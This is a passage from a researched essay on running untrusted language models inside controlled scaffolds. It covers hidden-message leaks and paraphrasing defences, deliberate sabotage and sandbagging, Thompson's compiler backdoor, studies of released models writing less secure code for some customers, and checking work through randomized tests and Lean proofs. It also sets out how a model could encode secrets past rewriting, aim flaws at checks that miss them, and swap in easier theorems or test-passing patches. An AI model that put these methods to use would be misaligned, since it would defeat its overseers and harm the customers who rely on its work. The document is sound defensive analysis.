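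Rewriting would probably stop fewer messages from a determined attacker. The messages in this test were not built to survive it, and Dimgba and Williams cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which models learned to keep communicating despite paraphrasing. Dimgba and Williams also counted a message as stopped if the receiver failed to recover all of it, so part of it might still have got through. A message encoded in the choice of facts will survive any rewriting that keeps those facts.

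Rewriting should at least slow a leak. Research on watermarks suggests that a message can survive rewording if it is spread over enough text, but Rinberg and colleagues estimate that each bit meant to survive needs a block of text with roughly 128 bits of entropy. If a letter had one bit of entropy per token, the firm's 17-bit bid would need about 2,200 tokens, or seven or eight letters, instead of the two it might take without rewriting.

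The main drawback of rewriting answers is that it can make them less accurate. In an engineering letter, changing "must not exceed" to "should not exceed" could be dangerous. Dimgba and Williams used only scores from models to check the quality of the rewritten answers. Code is even harder to rewrite safely. An automatic formatter can standardise its layout, but a more thorough rewrite may introduce bugs.

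The firm also has to trust the second model a little. If it had a fully trustworthy model that was good enough to write the letters, it could use that model from the start. But rewording takes much less skill than engineering, so a small model from a different supplier may be enough. The scaffold should show the second model only the draft, so that it can't leak anything else from the confidential files.

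### Fixed forms and absent secrets

The limit Rinberg and colleagues apply to tokens also holds for whole answers. If the scaffold accepts only N different answers, each can carry at most log₂ N bits, however cleverly someone has trained the weights.

Suppose the firm expands its one-bit standard reply about brackets into a form. The model states whether the bracket will hold, chooses a maximum load from 20 steps and adds one of five standard warnings. That makes 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 possible answers, or about 7.6 bits, so a 17-bit bid would take three forms to send. If an engineer independently calculates the load and corrects the first two entries, only the choice of warning can carry a message, which lowers the limit to 2.3 bits per form and raises the number of forms to eight. The form works without a detector or a sample of honest output, but it leaves no room to explain why a bracket will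 fail, which may be what the customer is paying to know.

The firm can recover some of the explanation by splitting the job into two runs. In the first, the model reads the confidential files and fills in the form. The scaffold then starts a second run, in which the model writes a letter using only the form and the customer's message. The letter can be as long and natural as the firm likes, but it can't contain more than 7.6 bits of information from the files, because only the form carries information from them into the second run. The model therefore can't mention any detail from the files that the form has no room for.

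For some secrets, a better option is to leave them out, as the firm already does with keys. To check whether a job needs the real bid price, for example, the firm can put a false one in the file and see whether the replies get worse. If they don't, the firm can leave the real price out.

Removing secrets from the input doesn't help with those the job requires, such as a bracket's dimensions. The model may also be able to estimate the bid from material costs and the firm's usual profit margin. If the firm has already fine-tuned the model on its old bids, removing them from the input does nothing, because the weights may have memorised them. Someone also has to go through the files and decide what to remove, which makes having a model read them less convenient.

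### Who would read the message

Someone who thinks a controlled scaffold makes hostile weights harmless might argue that a leak is useless without a recipient. Whoever trained a popular open-weight model couldn't have known which engineering firm would download it, let alone who the firm's customers would be.

The attacker doesn't have to choose a recipient in advance. If training fixes the secret key, anyone who has the key can try it on any text they find. Westphal and colleagues point out that an institution that uses such a model for its public communications unknowingly broadcasts its secrets. An attacker could try the key on the institution's manuals, web pages and product code.

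The recipient faces two practical difficulties. Staff may edit a letter before they send it, which can damage the message. In the experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, decoding also required the probabilities of the leading tokens. Some large providers don't disclose these probabilities, and the firm has no reason to print them in its letters. The researchers expect that an attacker could do without the probabilities by sending less information per token.

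The objection is strongest for a deployer whose model writes only for people inside the organisation. If three engineers read a report and then delete it, an outsider can't decode anything in it unless one of them passes it on or somebody breaks in. The engineering firm could get closer to this situation by keeping the model's free text in-house and sending customers only completed forms, or letters its own staff write from those forms.

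## Sabotage of delegated work

Sabotage is deliberately defective work delivered as if it were sound. Even if the engineering firm kept all its model's free text in-house, it would still use the model's code and calculations, and sabotage in those would harm the people who rely on them.

An honest error can spoil a product as badly as sabotage, but it is unintentional. An open refusal usually does less damage, because the firm knows it has received nothing and can give the job to someone else. Sandbagging, as researchers often call it, means deliberately working below one's ability, for example to look less capable in a test. It becomes sabotage when the weaker work is presented as sound and somebody depends on it.

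Sabotage by a language model can be deliberate whether or not the model has intentions, because the purpose can belong to whoever shaped its weights. For example, an attacker who trains a model to write flawed code for one customer has sabotaged that customer's software. Proof of sabotage would therefore have to come from evidence about the training, or from a pattern of faults that serves someone's purpose too well to be an accident.

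The firm should care whether a fault was sabotage or an honest error, though a customer whose bracket has just snapped may not. Honest errors fall more or less anywhere, and the firm's usual checks catch many of them. An attacker can pick the kind of fault those checks miss and aim it at one victim. The attacker also knows what to look for, while someone hoping to exploit an honest mistake has to find it first.

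### A fault that takes effect later

Suppose the firm's engineer accepts a stress-analysis program in which the model has hidden an error. Two months later, the firm may have deleted the model, but the program is running on a customer's computer with the customer's permissions, and an engineer there approves a bracket based on its output.

Each step the scaffold could have blocked was harmless when it happened. The model never exceeded its authority, because the damage depended on other people using theirs. An engineer accepted the code, a customer installed it, and someone approved the part.

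Matsuoka's list of what a leak needs has five conditions. A similar list for sabotage is shorter:

$$T \wedge W \wedge V \wedge U$$

Sabotage requires activation of the trigger (T), a work product that can contain the fault (W), acceptance of that work (V) and its use (U). It doesn't require a secret, an egress path or a recipient, so the defences against leaks (keeping keys out of the input, limiting the output, rewording every letter) don't prevent it. The firm can't remove the work product or its use without giving up its reason for running a model. It also can't be sure of preventing activation, since no test can show that the weights contain no trigger. The remaining defence is to reject faulty work, which depends on how well tests and reviewers can tell sound work from bad.

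Some sabotage, such as a security hole in a web application, does no damage until somebody exploits it, but that person never has to contact the firm. Other sabotage, such as a wrong load limit, can do damage without an accomplice.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture on accepting the Turing Award. It concerns a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. The attack has three steps:

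1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler. When it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it inserts an extra password that Thompson knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice that rule. Thompson therefore adds another, which applies when the compiler translates its own source code and inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. Thompson translates the altered compiler once, installs the result and deletes both rules from the source code.

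The source code of both programs is now clean, but each new compiler that the installed one builds contains the two rules, and each login program it builds accepts Thompson's password. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

The owner of a machine running Thompson's backdoored compiler may control every file, account and network connection on it. The compiler still violates no permission, because its job is to produce programs. The harm occurs later, when the login program it compiled uses its own authority to let Thompson in.

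Like Thompson's compromised compiler, a downloaded model is an unreadable file from elsewhere that writes programs. The model's output is easier to inspect, because it is source code that an engineer can read, whereas almost nobody reads a compiler's output. But it is harder to check by comparison. A compiler has a precise specification, so someone can check its output against that of a second compiler. Thousands of different programs would satisfy a request for a stress calculator, so even two uncompromised models will write different ones.

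### What tests of released models found

Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies reported that released models wrote less secure code when the prompt named certain customers. All three sell products or services that this finding makes more attractive. Nobody has publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a released model.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security software company CrowdStrike, reports tests on the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, without the filters that DeepSeek may put around its app. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a sentence saying whom the code was for, including one that named no customer or place. They sent every combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).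 On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

In CrowdStrike's tests, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable when the prompt named no customer or place, and 27.2 percent were when a sentence in the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, about 48 of them vulnerable in the first case and 68 in the second. If the sentence made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 such sentences, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about six would look significant by chance alone. The overall pattern is more convincing than the single Tibet result, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure.

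DeepSeek-R1 also refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan. A refusal isn't sabotage, because the customer can see that there is no code.

A smaller model, built on Meta's Llama and trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed the same biases more strongly. This loosely parallels the second rule in Thompson's compiler, because a model can pass its tendencies to another model trained on its output. A firm that chose the smaller model because its base was American would still get those biases.

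Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government and sells AI evaluation services, published *What's in America's Code?* in May 2026. The report compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. It mentions more than 2,800 trials. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, and the researchers scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities.

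The headline test asked for ordinary software, such as a console for managing user accounts, with or without a statement that it was for a US federal agency. Fox News matches the increases to the models: 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax and 5 percent for DeepSeek, with Kimi about the same. That leaves the 18 percent fall for Claude, which fits Booz Allen's statement that the American model's code became more secure. The refusal rates come from a separate set of mock government tasks that Beijing would oppose, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists them by model:

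| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's, so the results don't support a simple division by country.

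The 130 percent figure is hard to interpret. Booz Allen gives no margin of error. If the 1,016 scored programs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight, though the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times. In the appendix, Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals. That seems incomplete, because refusals averaged only 35 percent across the five models even on the China-related tasks, while 70 percent of all runs went unscored. Some runs were requests to audit existing code, which produces nothing new to score.

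The measure may also be misleading. The appendix calls Kimi's result a "vulnerability density", which suggests flaws per line. According to Booz Allen's webinar on the study, American models wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency. If the score is a density, extra harmless lines would lower it without removing any flaws.

Booz Allen found familiar flaws in the code, such as weak encryption or database queries that an attacker can hijack, but no backdoors. In the webinar, Justin Page, who leads the firm's security research team, compared the models to a builder who uses "weaker mortar" in a castle wall rather than adding a secret gate.

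The most tightly controlled of the three studies came from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models commercially and has released its own modified Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the test. Hirundo itself ran a 30-billion-parameter version of the original model and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, where users register, log in and store a private text. Only the phrase naming the customer changed. Hirundo then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark and counted the app as hackable if at least one succeeded.

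Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer. About 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor were hackable, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese defence contractor. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private texts, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. In a smaller test that added an instruction to write secure code, 74 percent of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59 percent for a neutral customer.

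*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes the limits of these figures. Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because that task showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. The gap may well be real for this web service but much smaller for most other software. As of 1 November, nobody outside Hirundo appeared to have replicated the result.

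### Why the code got worse

None of these studies shows deliberate sabotage. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and Hirundo says its study can't establish intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. Luria nevertheless calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than either study's conclusions.

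Some of the details don't fit sabotage well. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment script for a financial institution in Tibet, the model left secret values in the code and handled user data insecurely. But the script wasn't valid PHP, so it wouldn't have run, and the security holes would have been hard to exploit. In one of Booz Allen's military tests, MiniMax's code contained six imports of software packages that don't exist. The triggers are also among the first that a suspicious American would try, and Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at RAND, told Fox News that it was "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular ones.

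An attacker who wanted plausible deniability might prefer a small increase in ordinary flaws to a backdoor. The studies neither prove intent nor rule it out.

Many people who have looked at the results, including Heim, think they are probably a side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. CrowdStrike suggests that this training may have taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association then affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

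Booz Allen's webinar offers a more mundane possible mechanism, distraction. When the customer for an ordinary coding job was a federal agency, some models filled 70 to 150 lines of their working notes with arguments about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. This explanation is harder to check for Qwen3-Coder, the model with the largest change, because it doesn't fully expose such notes.

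Other evidence partly supports a political cause. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and 100 on topics sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the comparison models on the Chinese topics but not on the American ones. Hirundo trained Qwen3-Coder to drop its political alignment, after which none of the three gaps was statistically significant. In another comparison, though, the modified model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo takes this to mean that the effect had come to depend on the customer's type of organisation instead of its country.

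Kimi's behavior is a problem for this explanation. It refused about a third of politically sensitive jobs, citing Chinese law, yet its code was no worse when it was written for a US agency. Political training alone therefore can't be enough to degrade a model's code.

The difference could also lie in the prompts. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that Booz Allen had loaded its prompts with political and institutional keywords that no real official would use, and that such words may change a model's output anyway. Models do react to irrelevant details. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models from American companies programming puzzles with a description of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. The solve rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was on average 1.54 percentage points lower than with a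 neutral prompt, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better with every description. A gap between two customers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is hostile to one of them.

The prompt explanation is weaker for Hirundo's main result, where the two sentences differed only in whether the defence contractor was American or Chinese. Gupta and colleagues also found no systematic pattern in security flaws, and their effects on correctness were smaller than Hirundo's 11 points. A side effect of training seems the most likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1 and a reasonable one for Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen's results are harder to attribute to the weights. A company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, where the service running a model can change its behaviour. In the audit of DeepSeek-R1, for example, the copy hosted by Amazon didn't diverge on Chinese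 topics.

CrowdStrike and Hirundo ran the weights themselves in scaffolds they had built, and the model still wrote worse code for some customers. Luria explains why self-hosting offers no protection: "the weakness travels inside the code the model writes." Training might cause this by accident, but an attacker can also train a model to do it deliberately, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiment did using a year as the trigger.

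Because it controls the scaffold, the engineering firm could at least avoid telling the model who the customer is. That would have closed all the gaps in Hirundo's test, which depended on a single phrase. But deleting a name from the prompt is not enough in practice. Heim points out that an agent reads whole collections of files, and that the licence notice at the top of a source file often names the company or agency that owns it. A drawing number or the local building code could also identify the customer.

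### Ordinary defects as cover

Lampson noted that when a borrowed program does bad work, its caller at least has evidence of it. But that evidence doesn't show whether a model did the bad work deliberately, because honest models also write a lot of bad code.

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested more than 100 models over a year. Nearly all of the code they wrote compiled, but only 56 percent of it passed the security tests, almost unchanged from 55 percent at the start (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*).

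Ilya Kabanov tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83 to 95 percent of 200 tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Everyday requests are presumably less likely to provoke such flaws. Telling the models to follow good security practice improved the result on realistic tasks by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Making them analyse the threats first and review the code afterwards raised the share to between 47 and 56 percent, at four to five times the computing cost.

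In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model wrote planning notes describing the exact defence its code needed and then left that defence out. An investigator might treat such notes as proof of intent if a human programmer had written them, but this seems to be a common kind of mistake for language models.

A saboteur therefore has plenty of cover. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model is sabotaging work for a particular customer. Suppose also that a sabotaging model writes a hackable app 70 percent of the time and an honest one 59 percent, as in Hirundo's comparison. If the firm finds that an app is hackable, the odds of sabotage become

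$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.70}{0.59} \approx 0.012$$

The probability has risen from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent, so the firm will reasonably fix the flaw, attribute it to the kind of mistake common in AI-written code, and keep using the model.

Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, draws a more reassuring lesson from the same figures. Even in the better case, more than half of Qwen3-Coder's apps failed, so anyone who uses its code needs other checks anyway. A deployer that already treats every program as probably flawed has less to fear from a model that adds a few more similar flaws. This holds only if the checks catch deliberate flaws as often as accidental ones, and an attacker has good reason to choose flaws that the checks miss.

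### How many apps it takes to see a gap

The firm could look for sabotage in the totals, as Hirundo did. It would need to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A significance level of 5 percent means that if there is no real gap, the test will report one 5 percent of the time. A power of 80 percent means that if there is a real gap of the expected size, the test will detect it 80 percent of the time. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of hackable apps in the two groups. The number of apps needed in each group is approximately

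$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 59 and 70 percent,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.242 + 0.210)}{0.11^2} \approx 290$$

The firm would need about 290 apps for each customer, or 580 in all. Hirundo had 190 per customer, which gave it only about a 62 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size. Its result is still significant, with a probability of about 2.5 percent that chance alone would produce so large a gap. But the data are compatible with gaps from about 1 to 21 percentage points. With 190 apps per group, an observed gap must be nearly 10 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points, the study would usually have found no significant gap, and any significant result in that direction would have exaggerated the true one.

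A more cautious saboteur is much harder to detect, because halving the gap between the groups quadruples the number of apps needed. To tell 59 percent from 61 percent, the firm would need about 9,400 apps per group.

A tester also has to guess which customers to compare. Testing 27 customer descriptions against a neutral one would require a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent level by 27. Detecting a gap of 11 points would then take about 580 apps in each of 28 groups, or more than 16,000. That is feasible for a laboratory that can generate and attack apps automatically. A firm that relied on its real work and wrote 20 programs a year for one customer would need more than 14 years to collect the first 290.

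An attacker may not need to change the overall rate of flaws in the model's work. The model could insert one hidden flaw into one important program when a rare trigger appears, which would not visibly affect the totals.

### Beyond code

Code is the best-studied case, partly because researchers can run it and attack it. Organisations also ask models to summarise evidence, compare suppliers, audit software and carry out research, and this work can go wrong in ways that nobody can demonstrate by running a program.

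A compromised model can sabotage an audit by leaving out a finding. In one of Booz Allen's tests, models had to find 10 vulnerabilities planted in a program of about 700 lines. A compromised model that reported nine of them would have done well by most standards. But if its makers intended to use the tenth, the audit would be worse than none, because the customer would stop looking for vulnerabilities.

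A compromised model can also hide bias in its recommendations. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examines hidden intentions in language models, including commercial manipulation and unsafe coding. One of its test prompts asks whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng cars to friends who want something practical, cheap and sturdy. Reasonable people could pick either, so even if a model always found reasons to prefer the same company's cars, each answer could be defensible.

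Technical analysis also involves many choices that honest experts would make differently, and small biases multiply. Suppose a customer asks the engineering firm how long a welded steel bracket will last under repeated loading. For welded steel, engineers usually assume that the number of load cycles a part survives, N, falls with the cube of the stress σ:

$$N \propto \sigma^{-3}$$

The model has to decide how to simplify the shape of the bracket, where to measure the stress and how to describe a typical load. If each of these three decisions lowers the calculated stress by 5 percent, the predicted life grows by a factor of

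$$\left(0.95^3\right)^{-3} = 0.95^{-9} \approx 1.59$$

The report would give the customer a lifetime figure 59 percent higher than a neutral analysis would. An engineer who checked the arithmetic would find no mistakes and could challenge each decision only as a matter of judgement.

A model that runs experiments can drop a measurement that doesn't fit, stop when the results look right, or tune a rival method less carefully. Human researchers do these things without meaning harm. In control evaluations, which test whether oversight catches a model that is trying to misbehave, oversight has caught many sabotage attempts but not all.

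A sabotaged research result can also do damage by leading people to abandon a good option. If the firm asks the model to test a cheaper alloy and the model falsely reports that it cracks, the firm will probably drop the idea. Since no brackets are then made from the alloy, no failure or customer complaint prompts anyone to repeat the test.

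## Work that can be checked without trusting its author

Sabotage does damage only if somebody accepts the faulty work. For some jobs, a short program written by the deployer can check whether an answer is right, no matter who or what produced it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Jobs like this best support the claim that a controlled scaffold makes hostile weights harmless.

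### Weak checkers and powerful authors

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave the idea a general form in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little that a statement x is true. The verifier V can toss coins to decide what to ask. If x is true, an honest prover should nearly always succeed. If x is false, V has to resist every possible prover P*:

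$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after questioning } P^*] \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the verifier repeats the exchange k times with fresh random coin flips and accepts only if every round succeeds, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This bound holds for every prover, including a compromised model, whatever triggers its bad behavior and however capable it is.

Blum and Kannan applied similar reasoning to ordinary software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker examines one answer at a time and does not certify the program that produced it. If the answer is wrong, the checker almost always reports a fault. Because it runs on every answer, including any that a trigger has affected, it avoids the main weakness of testing a model in advance. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than the job itself, partly so that it couldn't repeat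 the program's method along with its mistakes.

### Freivalds's test

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple checker for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in engineering software. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose the engineering firm gives its model two n × n matrices, A and B, and the model returns a matrix C that it presents as their product. The scaffold then does the following:

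1. It picks a column r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, to get A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r to get Cr.
4. It rejects C if the two columns differ.

A correct C always passes. Here is a small case in which the model has changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

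If both bits of r are 1, A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the scaffold rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both products are (19, 43) and the scaffold misses the error. It catches this error only when the second bit is 1, which happens half the time.

No wrong answer can do better than that. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of the column Dr is then

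$$(Dr)_i = d\,r_j + s$$

where s depends only on the other bits. Whatever those bits are, the entry equals s when r_j is 0 and s + d when r_j is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and at least half of all choices of r expose the error. After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing a wrong product is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

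which is less than one in a million.

The standard method of multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. Each trial takes at most three million, so 20 trials take about 6 percent as many as multiplying the matrices.

The scaffold has to choose r after it receives C, because a model that knew r in advance could build a wrong answer that passes. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds its results, the scaffold must tolerate small differences, and a hostile model could hide small errors within that tolerance.

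### Code with a proof attached

Most programs don't have a test as neat as Freivalds's, but their authors can sometimes supply a proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula described a system in which the recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the parts of memory the program may read. The author sends machine code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's own software works out from the code what the proof must establish, then checks each step. Tampering with the code usually invalidates the proof, and if the proof still passes, the altered code obeys the policy.

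The author does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient has to trust only the policy and the checking software. Because the proof concerns machine code, the recipient doesn't have to trust the compiler. But a policy on memory access would not have caught the extra password that Thompson's compiler inserted, since a login program can accept a second password without reading any memory it shouldn't.

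### Proofs that nobody has read

AI agents have now written formal proofs far longer than anyone could check by hand. They write these proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics in which software can check every step. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of how its author found it.

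In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the work took 11 days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that when Andrew Wiles presented the first human proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles took another year to fix it.

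The agents made many mistakes. Some of the intermediate statements they wrote were false, and about an hour and a half before the end, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma. These errors slowed the work but could not have made the final theorem false, because the kernel would have rejected any proof that relied on a false statement, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

In October the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems that the work exposed in the published record, so in this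 case the automatic check was stricter than decades of human refereeing.

### What people still have to inspect

Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the one they wanted proved. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes language models that replace the original problem with an easier one and prove that instead. To catch this, a person can write the statement in a separate file, and software can compare it with what the model proved. Anthropic's team did this for Fermat's Last Theorem.

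The definitions behind the statement matter too. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Many concepts the agents defined for the proof were narrower than the standard ones, but this couldn't weaken the result, because the team also derived the version of the theorem in Lean's main public library. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to inspect because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If somebody defined one family too broadly, the theorem might still be true but would be weaker than mathematicians think.

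Finally, someone has to examine the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so the manual recommends building a suspect proof in a sandbox, then replaying the result through Lean's kernel outside the sandbox. Even then, the user relies on the sandbox, the comparison software, the kernel and Lean's underlying logic.

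This caution proved justified in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a formal report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that the bug let a malicious author prove anything, even under the recommended procedure. Nanoda, a separately written checker, didn't have that bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

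Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a separate flaw that was easier to spot. Lean marked a few lines of nonsense as a valid proof because they exploited a mismatch between its logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code that carries it out. The proof's list of assumptions included an extra one, that the compiled code is correct, so anyone who read the list would have seen the problem. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, and both the kernel and nanoda accepted it.

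A proof kernel is much closer than billions of weights to Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to test completely, and programmers can at least find and fix a bug in it.

### What a specification leaves out

A specification is a precise description of what counts as correct work, and a checker can only enforce what it contains. The blog post kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that for any data under a gigabyte,

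$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data}$$

That theorem alone would also hold for a pair of programs that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing.

The blogger had an AI agent test lean-zip with malformed input. More than 105 million runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code. They did expose a bug in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program runs on, and a way to crash lean-zip with a tiny file whose header listed an enormous data size. The crash was in the code that reads file headers, about which the agents had proved nothing. Someone who wanted to sabotage a verified program would put the flaw in unproved code like this.

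Tests are a much looser kind of specification than theorems. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company describes asking two models to repair six recently discovered security flaws, all of which needed complicated fixes. It analysed 6,080 patches:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
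| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixes were fragile. One of the flaws let attackers run commands by sending specially written text to a component that evaluated it. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which stopped the sample attack but might not stop one that didn't need those characters. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe this pattern in the full study, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, as guard code that satisfies the tests without addressing the root cause.

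The exact percentages are doubtful. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler notes that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the researchers didn't use the models' highest reasoning settings. Newer models have since surpassed these two and may well do better at this task. But Wheeler also cites a later review in which 86 percent of the patches examined blocked the attack the researchers had supplied. This supports the point about tests, because a firm that accepted every patch that stopped the known attack would have accepted most of them, including many that 1Password judged not to have removed the flaw.

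The grading also had a specification problem. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, points out that the two models graded the patches and matched human reviewers' grades only 65.9 percent of the time. For one flaw in the Linux kernel, the graders treated the maintainers' official repair as the right answer, but that repair contained a bug, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. According to the critique, 248 of the models' patches had the same bug, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them.

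Better tests would help. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that developers who fix a flaw themselves often add tests that also reflect its root cause and the best way to fix it. But whoever writes such tests must first understand the flaw, and by then may be close to a fix.

The flaws in 1Password's patches came from models that nobody suspects of sabotage. A compromised model could introduce the same kinds of flaws on purpose, as with the insecure code that some released models write for certain customers. It could also choose flaws that the deployer's tests don't cover.

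### Work without a specification

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Much of what organisations ask of a model has no question precise enough for this. The engineering firm can check parts of most jobs automatically, but what it can't check is often what the customer is paying for:

| Job | What software can check | What it can't decide |
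|---|---|---|
| Calculating stresses in a bracket | Whether the solution satisfies the equations | Whether the equations describe the bracket |
| Summarising a project file | Whether each quotation and number is in the file | Whether the summary omits something important |
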